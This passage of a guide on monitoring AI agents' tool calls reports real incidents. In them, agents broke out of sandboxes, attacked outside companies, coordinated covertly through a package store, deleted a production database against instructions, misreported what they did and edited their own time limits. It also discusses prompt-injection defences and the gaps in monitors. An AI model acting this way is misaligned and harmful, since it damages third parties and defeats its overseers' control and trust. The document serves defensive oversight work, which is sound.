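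These results are limited evidence about tool calls. The study has 16.7 observations per account, close to the median of 16 techniques, which suggests that it counts each technique once per account, no matter how often the attacker used it. If so, it measures how many different techniques an account used and not how many calls it made, and an account that ran one scan would look the same as one that ran 100,000.

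The score is also Anthropic's own judgement, and an attack that the model mostly carries out will score highly on the model's contribution almost by definition. Guru and colleagues checked for one such circularity by removing technical sophistication from the score, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. But the case for orchestration rests mainly on GTG-1002, not on a correlation across all 832 accounts. Every account in the study was malicious, so the data can't show how many honest security testers also use a model for lateral movement, and a rule that ranks known attackers well could still produce mostly false alerts in ordinary traffic.

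### A count that should have been zero

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

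In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. Across four runs it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told a made-up company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. Claude published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

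In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

A count of high-risk calls would have been almost useless here. The task was to break into machines, so scans and password guesses were normal in every run. Anthropic had to review 141,006 runs to find six that affected real organisations, too few to visibly change the total.

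A count of internet connections would have been more useful. Machines that are supposed to be offline have a baseline of zero, so a single connection is a spike, and recognizing it doesn't require 28 days of history or a standard deviation. A count of the distinct machines that a run contacts would also have been more useful, because an exercise with a handful of simulated hosts shouldn't reach 9,000 machines.

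Nobody was watching such a count, or at least nobody acted on one. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and found all three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

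Anthropic names misconfiguration as the cause and calls the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. The call count alone probably wouldn't have led a reviewer to that conclusion. A connection from a machine that should be offline shows that something crossed the boundary, but not whether the boundary was misconfigured or the agent bypassed a working restriction. A reviewer could quickly check by sending a harmless request from an identical machine with no agent on it. If the request gets through, the configuration is wrong.

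A wrong setting also doesn't explain everything the models did. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's date was in 2026. The misconfiguration is clear by the test in the first section, since the intended settings would have stopped the calls. But a reviewer with only counts couldn't tell that one model stopped on its own while another carried on.

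### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke through a security barrier and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and they started looking for ways to cheat.

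Their machines had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store. They first used the store to exchange messages, then exploited vulnerabilities in it to reach the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier, and some of them came from exactly the kind of activity that counts measure:

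| Date | Sign | Type of count | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see what answers | Distinct destinations | Responders linked it to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The package store stopped working after sustained high-volume agent activity | Volume | Took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
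| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related API calls | A rare type of call | Stopped the active ExploitGym runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The outage, about the crudest volume alarm possible, came a week before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several of them. The responders on 27 June knew about the sweep and connected it to the right evaluation, but they also had an innocent explanation, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. A better count wouldn't have helped them much, because they needed a rule about what such an agent was never allowed to do.

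Tracking the first use of each type of call would have given much more warning than tracking call volume. The first known case of an agent writing its own file to the package store was on 20 April, 82 days before the attack began. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. Agents were supposed to fetch packages from the store, so the count of writes should have been close to zero, but this is an inference, and the store's normal traffic may include more writes. On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights and created two new administrator accounts, which no evaluation should need to do.

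METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or more than 500 an hour. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. About 700 of the 1,200 agents went on to take part in the attack.

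But at most about 6 per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part, so a chart of all the agents' calls might not have changed much. A chart of directories created in the package store almost certainly would have, because those that took part sent their messages by creating directories there.

Hugging Face was the target of the attack. The Decoder reports roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute, which is not an unusual rate of requests for a platform of that size. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, and says that correlating those signals exposed the break-in. OpenAI says that the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13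 hours, so a team that looked at a chart once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

None of these counts would have identified the cause. Hugging Face reasonably concluded from what it could see that an outside attacker was responsible, and reported the incident to law enforcement, but no person had directed the attack. In the terms used here, the main cause was a model's mistake, so a reviewer who had to choose between misuse and misconfiguration would have been wrong either way. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and attributes it to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. Shared credentials for the package store made the incident worse, and OpenAI removed them from new runs in early July.

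Credentials eventually linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which had not contributed to the attack. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

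Even with full records, people can disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions online. METR's investigators, who read the agents' messages and reasoning with the help of other models, think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

### Harm from a single call

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the production database of an application he was building. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

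A deletion like this adds one high-risk call, so the count at the invented shop would go from 160 to 161, still below the chart's limit of 236. A count of deleted records would jump from zero to thousands, but only after the records were gone. Lemkin discovered the loss himself while working with the agent, sooner than any daily chart would have shown it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and production databases. This suggests that the deletion was partly a misconfiguration, since a proper separation would have stopped it, and partly a model's mistake, since the agent ignored an instruction. The call count doesn't help with this inference, because one deletion is counted the same way whether the cause is a confused model, a missing safeguard or an angry employee with access to the agent.

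The malicious Python package in Anthropic's evaluation is a similar case. Claude took many steps before it could publish the package, including failed attempts to pay for a phone number and a search for an email provider that would accept it. These steps might have stood out in a log, but the harm to 15 systems came from one upload.

When a tool can do this much damage in one call, its call count is mainly useful before an incident, as evidence that the agent doesn't need permission to use the tool.

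### The same call to a different target

The four runs in which Claude attacked a real company show how little a monitor may learn from the choice of tool. The exercise called for scanning for weaknesses and trying stolen credentials, and only the address was wrong. A catalogue that sorts tools by what they can do would have put the permitted attack and the real one in the same tier, and so would a rule based on the commands but not their destination.

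In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't learn of it until August. If the agent used a browser or a web request, a count of calls by tool would have put the visit in the same row as a visit to software documentation. A count by destination could have shown the portal as new.

The count would still have been one, which is poor evidence of the cause. Somebody may have sent the agent there without authority, a network rule may have been missing, or the agent may have gone somewhere its task didn't require. A patient could also legitimately ask an agent to look up her own claim. To tell these apart, a reviewer would need to know the agent's task, whose credentials it used, and which sites it was meant to reach. This too is an inference from the nature of the count.

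Flagging new destinations is more useful for some jobs than others. The invented shop's support agent deals with one courier's website and a few internal systems, so a connection to a health portal would stand out. A research agent may visit hundreds of new websites a day, so for that agent an organisation would do better to put certain destinations, such as government portals and health services, in the high tier and count visits to those.

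### Permitted calls in a harmful order

In the espionage campaign, each job the attackers gave Claude looked legitimate on its own. Checking whether a password works, listing the tables in a database and summarising a large file are all routine tasks, but doing them in that order on someone else's network amounts to breaking in and stealing data.

The agents on OpenAI's message board started talking to each other using credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they didn't need a vulnerability. METR notes that creating the directories required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that the package store wasn't designed to keep users from communicating. An audit for calls made without permission would have flagged none of the messages.

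Software that checks calls one at a time can miss the same problems. Microsoft says its agent governance toolkit, which checks agents' actions against an organisation's policies, does not yet correlate sequences of allowed calls.

Counting combinations within a session only partly helps. The shop can already count sessions that read private data, take in outside text and send something out, but if one session finds a password and another uses it, neither contains the full sequence. The Hugging Face attack was spread over many sessions in this way. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in other runs could pick them up. The espionage framework likewise divided its work among copies of Claude and tracked the overall plan itself.

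To connect such sessions, an organisation has to look for what they share. A credential that first appears in one session's results and then in another session's arguments is a strong link, and software can search for it without reading any conversations. A keyed hash of each credential would be enough, so the log needn't contain the credentials. This search wouldn't have revealed who was behind the attack, but it might have linked dozens of sessions that looked unremarkable individually and would have looked very odd as a group.

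The other remedy is to use detectors that read whole traces. OpenAI says the monitoring of agents' reasoning it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its own new system and already knew what had happened, but the claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning.

### Actions that never reach the log

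Some of the most harmful steps in these incidents were not tool calls. On 11 July one of OpenAI's agents planted a small script on Hugging Face's machines. Every five seconds the script fetched a file of commands from a public dataset, ran any new ones and uploaded the results. To run more commands, the agents only had to edit the file. Their own logs could show this as writing to a dataset, which is ordinary activity on Hugging Face, while the commands themselves ran on Hugging Face's machines.

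Similarly, Claude's log would show that it uploaded the malicious Python package, but not the 15 installations, which took place elsewhere. When Claude noticed some of the installations, it thought the scanners were scripted characters in the exercise.

Network monitoring can recover part of this. A script that checks for commands every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day, a pace no person would keep up. Hugging Face could see those requests, but OpenAI mostly couldn't, so OpenAI would have had weaker evidence even though it was responsible for the agent.

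An agent may also interfere with the record. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated misstated some of the agent's calls, always on a small scale. But OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may refer to different records. Either way, tampering is another reason to count calls at the gateway.

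## Responding to alerts and testing the monitor

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's alarm worked, but responders looked at the alert about the company's own agents and let the run continue. An organisation that sets up alerts also has to decide beforehand what each one will trigger and who will have time to look at it.

### Seven responses and their costs

The invented shop can choose among seven responses, from the cheapest to the most disruptive:

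| Response | What happens | Delay | Lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The software marks the session for later reading | None | None |
| Notify | A reviewer gets a message | None for the customer | A few minutes of the reviewer's time |
| Limit the rate | Each account gets at most three refunds a day | Until the next day, for a few customers | Almost none |
| Require approval | A person approves each of the 140 high-risk refunds | Minutes by day, until morning at night | 4.7 staff hours a day, at two minutes each |
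| Switch to read-only | The agent looks things up but changes nothing | Hours | 2,900 calls a day pass to staff |
| Revoke credentials | A tool stops working for everything that uses the same password | Until someone issues a new one | Tasks left half done |
| Stop the agent | All sessions end | Until the restart | 2,000 sessions a day pass to staff |

The response to an alert should restrict as little of the agent's work as the evidence allows. When somebody hijacked the hotel's account, blocking refunds to that account would have been enough, and a false alarm would only have delayed the hotel's money by a few hours. When the agent had the wrong permission, the shop could have restored the agent's old read-only database password.

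A rate limit can contain losses even when nobody is awake to respond to an alert. The hijacker collected 88 refunds of just under €50 each, or up to €4,400 in total. A limit of three refunds per account per day would have kept the loss under €150. It would also have delayed the finance team's month-end run, so their account needs an exemption, preferably one that covers only orders on the warehouse's list of returned goods.

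The agent must not be able to change its own limits. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster (Passi and Singh, 2026, *The Oversight Fallacy*).

Stopping the agent is the most drastic response, but it may not be enough. A thief who has copied the agent's password can keep using it, so the shop has to revoke it too. Scripts the agent has started on other machines also keep running.

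### Why irreversible calls need a check first

The monitor counts a call only after the agent has made it, so the count can at best stop the next call. The hijacker's refunds started at 02:10, when few customers were around. The day's total would have passed the limit of 236 only in the afternoon, once there were enough ordinary refunds on top of the 140 extra calls.

Reacting quickly may help little, as an incident reported by OpenAI shows. The company had told an internal model to report an experiment's results only on Slack, its chat system. The model got around its network restrictions and published the results on GitHub as an entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

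For calls like these, the shop needs a check that runs before the tool. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends putting the check in ordinary software outside the agent, because an attacker can get a model to ignore rules that exist only in its instructions. In the AWS design, the gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. The rules can depend on the user's role, the call's arguments and the time of day.

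New rules can block legitimate work, so AWS offers a mode that logs a rule's decisions without enforcing them. Suppose the shop tries out a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the goods. After two weeks, it might find in the logs that the rule would have blocked a €46.90 refund for a €42 kettle because the refund included €4.90 for postage. The shop can then fix the rule before it affects any customers.

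A person has to decide when a rule can't. AWS recommends human approval for calls that write to databases, send external email or move money. The agent waits for an answer, and if none comes within a set time, the request goes to someone else so that a legitimate action doesn't get stuck unnoticed. The approver also needs enough information to judge the request. A message with only "Approve refund of €49.99?" encourages the approver to say yes, but adding the order price, the complaint and the customer's last five refunds may lead them to question it.

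The shop can also delay some irreversible calls so that there is time to cancel them. For example, it could hold every refund for an hour before sending it to the payment company, so a reviewer could still cancel it. Few customers would mind the wait.

### RATION: separate limits for each task

A limit of three refunds a day treats every customer alike. *RATION*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the search company Perplexity and two universities, sets limits for each task instead. The researchers built it mainly against indirect prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that the agent reads. It works in four steps:

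1. Before deployment, a language model groups past requests by purpose. One group in the customer-service tests covers cancellations, returns, exchanges, refunds and goodwill credit. For each group, RATION lists the tools that harmless past runs used. It also measures three quantities in each run: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens. The 95th percentile of each quantity becomes a soft limit.
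2. When a request arrives, a language model picks the matching group and extracts any limits that the user stated. A user can restrict a value (send the report only to this address), a single call (at most $200 per transfer) or a total (at most three emails).
3. Ordinary code checks each call against these limits before it runs. Only calls that do run count towards the totals.
4. If a call breaks a stated limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list, the code blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke. If a call would exceed a soft limit, the code holds it and asks the agent to reread the original request. The agent can then drop the call or propose it again.

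A stated limit is hard because a call that exceeds it goes against what the user asked for. A soft limit comes only from statistics on past runs, and up to 5 per cent of ordinary runs will exceed it, so blocking those calls would disrupt legitimate work. The list of tools also comes from past runs, but it is a hard limit, so a sensible new way of doing a task will fail if it uses a tool that isn't on the list.

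After each intervention, the soft limit rises to 1.5 times its previous value, so that RATION doesn't keep interrupting the agent at the same level of activity. Suppose the limit is 10 calls and the task needs 50. RATION holds the 11th call, and the limit becomes 15. It then holds the 16th, 23rd and 34th calls, which raises the limit to just over 50. The agent has to reconsider four times, whereas a limit fixed at 10 would hold each of the last 40 calls.

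The drawback of a soft limit is that an agent will get the call through if it keeps proposing it. The researchers chose soft limits for tests without a user present, and suggest that a live system ask the user instead.

They tested RATION on four benchmarks. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker gets what they wanted, and task success is the share in which the agent does what the user asked. Each cell gives the result without RATION and then with it:

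| Benchmark | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION lowered task success by at most five percentage points without an attack, with a margin of error of about 12 points. A stricter defence, which fixes the set of tools before the agent starts, cut attack success on DTap further, to 11.2 per cent, but task success under attack fell to 27.3 per cent. RATION also requires extra model use, which raised total tokens by 6 to 53 per cent in the comparisons of token use.

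In DTap's customer-service tasks, which are the closest to the invented shop's work, attack success fell from 40.6 to 4.0 per cent. With four other models, it ended between 6.9 and 15.8 per cent.

Most of the protection came from the limits that users had stated. When the researchers added controls one after another on AgentDyn, the stated limits cut attack success from 53.7 to 9.1 per cent, the list of tools cut it to 5.9 per cent, and the soft limits, which count calls within a task, cut it to 1.4 per cent. In DTap's telecom tasks, the soft limits made no difference to attack success.

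When the researchers let attackers adapt to RATION, attack success in the telecom tasks rose from 6.4 to as much as 15.7 per cent. All the successful automated attacks used altered tool descriptions, and restoring the trusted descriptions cut the rate to 1.2 per cent. In one case, the altered description told the agent to round bills up. The agent looked up the right bill, $75.89, but told the customer it was $80. A monitor of tool calls could not have caught this error because every tool call was correct.

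RATION also reduced unsafe behaviour when there was no attack. In 12 web tasks where a requested page was missing, agents without a defence did something unsafe in 83.3 per cent of runs, mostly by probing other pages. Agents with RATION never did, but with only 12 tasks, their true rate of unsafe runs could still be over 20 per cent.

RATION treats the user's request as trustworthy, which makes sense for an assistant working for its owner. The shop would have to change that assumption before using this method, because its users are customers and some of them are fraudsters. If a thief asks for 140 refunds, RATION would accept 140 as the stated total. The shop's hard limits therefore have to come from its own records, such as the price of the order.

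### OpenAI's pause and return

Limits based on past runs are hard to set for a new kind of model because it has few past runs. OpenAI met this problem when it let a limited group use the model that entered the public contest internally, under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It spent an hour looking for the gap in its network restrictions. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

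Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to do better. Finally, it added its monitor of whole action sequences and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

Replaying past misbehaviour, as OpenAI did to test these safeguards, is useful and takes few resources. But the model doesn't always do the same thing twice, so an unwanted action may be missing from a replay by chance. One missed action that OpenAI judged low-severity was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, but it did no harm because it timed out. The command would probably have scored higher if OpenAI had rated it by its worst plausible result, as the shop's catalogue does.

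OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked the attack on Hugging Face to agents in a hacking test. The account covers the internal use of one model, so it is consistent with that finding but provides no evidence about agents that work elsewhere in the company.

A second, wider pause followed. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and an upcoming model's growing hacking ability as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI restored a more limited and secure way to run code and assessed workloads one by one, starting with safety research. It kept a significant number paused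 until it could move them to better-protected systems. Restarting can take far more work than stopping, so the shop should write down in advance which of its agent's tasks to restart first.

### Sizing the alert load

Whether anybody reads an alert depends on simple arithmetic:

hours of review a day = alerts a day × minutes per alert ÷ 60

Suppose the invented shop has one misused session among its 2,000 a day, and an alert takes 12 minutes to review. The detector gives each session a score, and the shop chooses the score at which it raises an alert:

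| Threshold | Misuse flagged | Normal sessions flagged | Alerts a day | Review a day | Misused sessions missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 3% | 61 | 12.2 hours | 1.5 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 21 | 4.2 hours | 3 |
| High | 70% | 0.3% | 7 | 1.3 hours | 9 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.1% | 2.5 | 0.5 hours | 15 |

The shop's one reviewer has three hours a day to read alerts, enough for 15. At the middle threshold, six alerts a day go unread. If she picks alerts at random, she will see only about 65 per cent of the misuse. At the high threshold, she would see 70 per cent in less than half the time. Better still, she could keep the middle threshold and read from the highest score down until her time runs out, provided the shop records how many alerts she didn't reach.

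Whether to hire a second reviewer depends on what a missed case costs. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one takes about 85 more hours of review a month and catches six more misused sessions. At €25 an hour, that is roughly €350 for each extra session caught, which is too much to pay to catch a €50 refund but worth paying to catch a fraud like the one at the hotel.

If nobody works over the weekend, 42 alerts will have built up by Monday morning, including some about money transferred out on Friday night.

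Large companies can keep the number of alerts manageable, but only with very selective monitors. OpenAI ran one for five months over tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day, and many of these came from OpenAI's own planned attacks. None reached the highest severity level.

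Tired reviewers miss things even when there are enough of them to handle the expected number of alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, and that critical signals routinely get lost among false alarms. Burnout doesn't measure missed alerts, but overload plausibly causes both. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a laboratory that tests agents on biology tasks, add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting errors. For example, someone who has approved 3,000 correct refunds in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely.

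The monitor also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's filters for harmful output, which once added 23 per cent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic cut this to about 1 per cent by running the expensive check only on what a lighter one had flagged. They also expect logging every reasoning step, model call and message to become impractically expensive for a bank with many agents. They suggest logging less and monitoring risky deployments more heavily, and mention that network engineers sometimes record only one packet in 1,000. At that rate, the shop would record about one high-risk call a week.

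### Testing the monitor

A quiet month may mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor doesn't work. The shop can tell the difference by causing some trouble itself. It can plant misconfigurations and run misuse drills, in which a colleague plays the fraudster under agreed rules:

| Tier | Planted misconfiguration | Misuse drill |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The customer lookup can also reach a file of made-up customers | A tester gets the agent to read out 50 of those records, one at a time |
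| Medium | The return-label tool loses its daily limit | A tester obtains 30 labels for test orders |
| High | The approval limit for test accounts rises from €50 to €500 | A tester gets the same test orders refunded twice, to the shop's own bank account |

One manager outside the review team should know the plan, keep a sealed list of the test sessions and be able to stop the test. The reviewers shouldn't know the test date. Afterwards, the organization has to remove the test calls from its baseline and undo every planted setting, since any left in place could cause a real incident.

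The most important results are the share of drills the monitor caught and the time until somebody noticed. If it catches 16 of 20, the rate is 80 per cent, but with so few drills the true rate could be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. The shop should report the misses next to the typical time to notice, because the average time falls when the monitor misses a drill it would otherwise have caught slowly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose measuring the time to contain an attack, which would include the hours between noticing a fraud and finding somebody with the authority to block the account.

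Drills test only for problems that somebody has thought of. To find others, a reviewer can read random sessions that the monitor did not flag. This is a good way to find common faults, but it can easily miss rare ones. If she reads 300 of a month's 60,000 sessions and finds nothing wrong, 1 per cent of the sessions, or 600, could still be bad.

She learns more by sampling sessions where harm is likely. About 3,600 sessions a month contain at least one high-risk call. If she reads 300 of these and finds nothing, at most about 36 bad sessions are likely to remain in that group. Reading them takes about 25 hours at five minutes a session. This sample provides no evidence about the other 56,400 sessions, where somebody may be copying customer records through low-risk lookups, so a few of those sessions belong in the sample too.

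If she finds misuse, she can estimate the share of all misuse that the monitor catches. Suppose two of the 300 are bad, which suggests about 24 in the whole group, and alerts led to another 27 cases that month. The monitor then caught 27 of about 51, or 53 per cent. With only two cases, though, the true share could be anywhere from about 24 to 90 per cent, so the shop should pool several months of results before drawing conclusions.

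Reports from staff and customers are another independent way to test the monitor. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and a skilful deception might escape both them and the monitor.

### Questions for an assessor

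Passi and Singh warn that organisations often make people responsible for an agent without giving them the time, knowledge or authority to intervene, so they take the blame for failures they couldn't have prevented. An internal auditor or outside assessor should therefore ask for live demonstrations and choose the test days herself.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the catalogue list everything the agent can reach? | A fresh list of tools, requested with the live agent's credentials, next to the catalogue |
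| 2. Which calls need approval, and what enforces it? | A refund above the limit on a test order, and the record of its refusal |
| 3. Does the log contain every call? | One day's log compared with the payment company's statement |
| 4. Have the tiering rules changed? | The dated versions of the rules, and last year's counts under the current one |
| 5. Is the baseline clean? | Its dates, the days left out and why, and notes on the sessions somebody read |
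| 6. Who can act on an alert at three in the morning? | The rota, that person's permissions and the times of the last five responses |
| 7. How many alerts does nobody read? | Alerts raised, read and resolved each month, with the hours spent |
| 8. What does the monitor miss? | Results of all drills, including failures, and of the random reviews |
| 9. How fast can staff stop the agent, and what keeps running? | A timed stop, followed by a search for live passwords, scripts and queued payments |
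| 10. What records can the organisation get from its suppliers after an incident? | The contract clause, and one record that the supplier has actually handed over |

A missing document is easier to fix than a weak answer to the sixth question. AWS recommends reviewing permissions every quarter, which would also be a sensible schedule for revisiting the first two questions.

### Reporting high-risk calls each month

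The statement "High-risk calls rose 9 per cent in September" could be accurate and still mislead the invented shop's directors. Suppose these calls rose from 4,960 in August to 5,420 in September. The shop also had 4,000 more sessions in September. At the usual 0.08 high-risk calls per session, those sessions would account for 320 of the 460 extra calls, and the hijacked hotel account made the other 140.

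The September total isn't even unusual. With 66,000 sessions, the shop should expect about 5,280 high-risk calls, give or take 290, so a month with a serious fraud falls within the normal range. A report that gave only the total and called it normal would hide the one thing the directors needed to know. A better report fits on half a page:

| Item | September 2026 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Definition | High tier by call, rules version 13, the same in both months |
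| High-risk calls | 5,420 in 66,000 sessions, or 0.082 per session (August: 0.080) |
| Expected range | 4,990 to 5,570 |
| Known causes of the rise | 320 from more sessions, 140 from one hijacked account |
| Confirmed harm | 88 fraudulent refunds, up to €4,400 |
| Alerts | 220 raised, 220 read, 23 confirmed as misuse |
| Drills | 5 run, 4 caught; the monitor missed the copied customer records |
| Random review | 300 of about 4,000 sessions with high-risk calls; none bad, but up to 40 could be |
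| Gaps in the log | Six hours on 11 September, since recovered |

Managers are most likely to cut the lines on drills and gaps, since these make the operation look worse. Without them, the directors can't tell whether little misuse occurred in a month or the monitor detected little of it.
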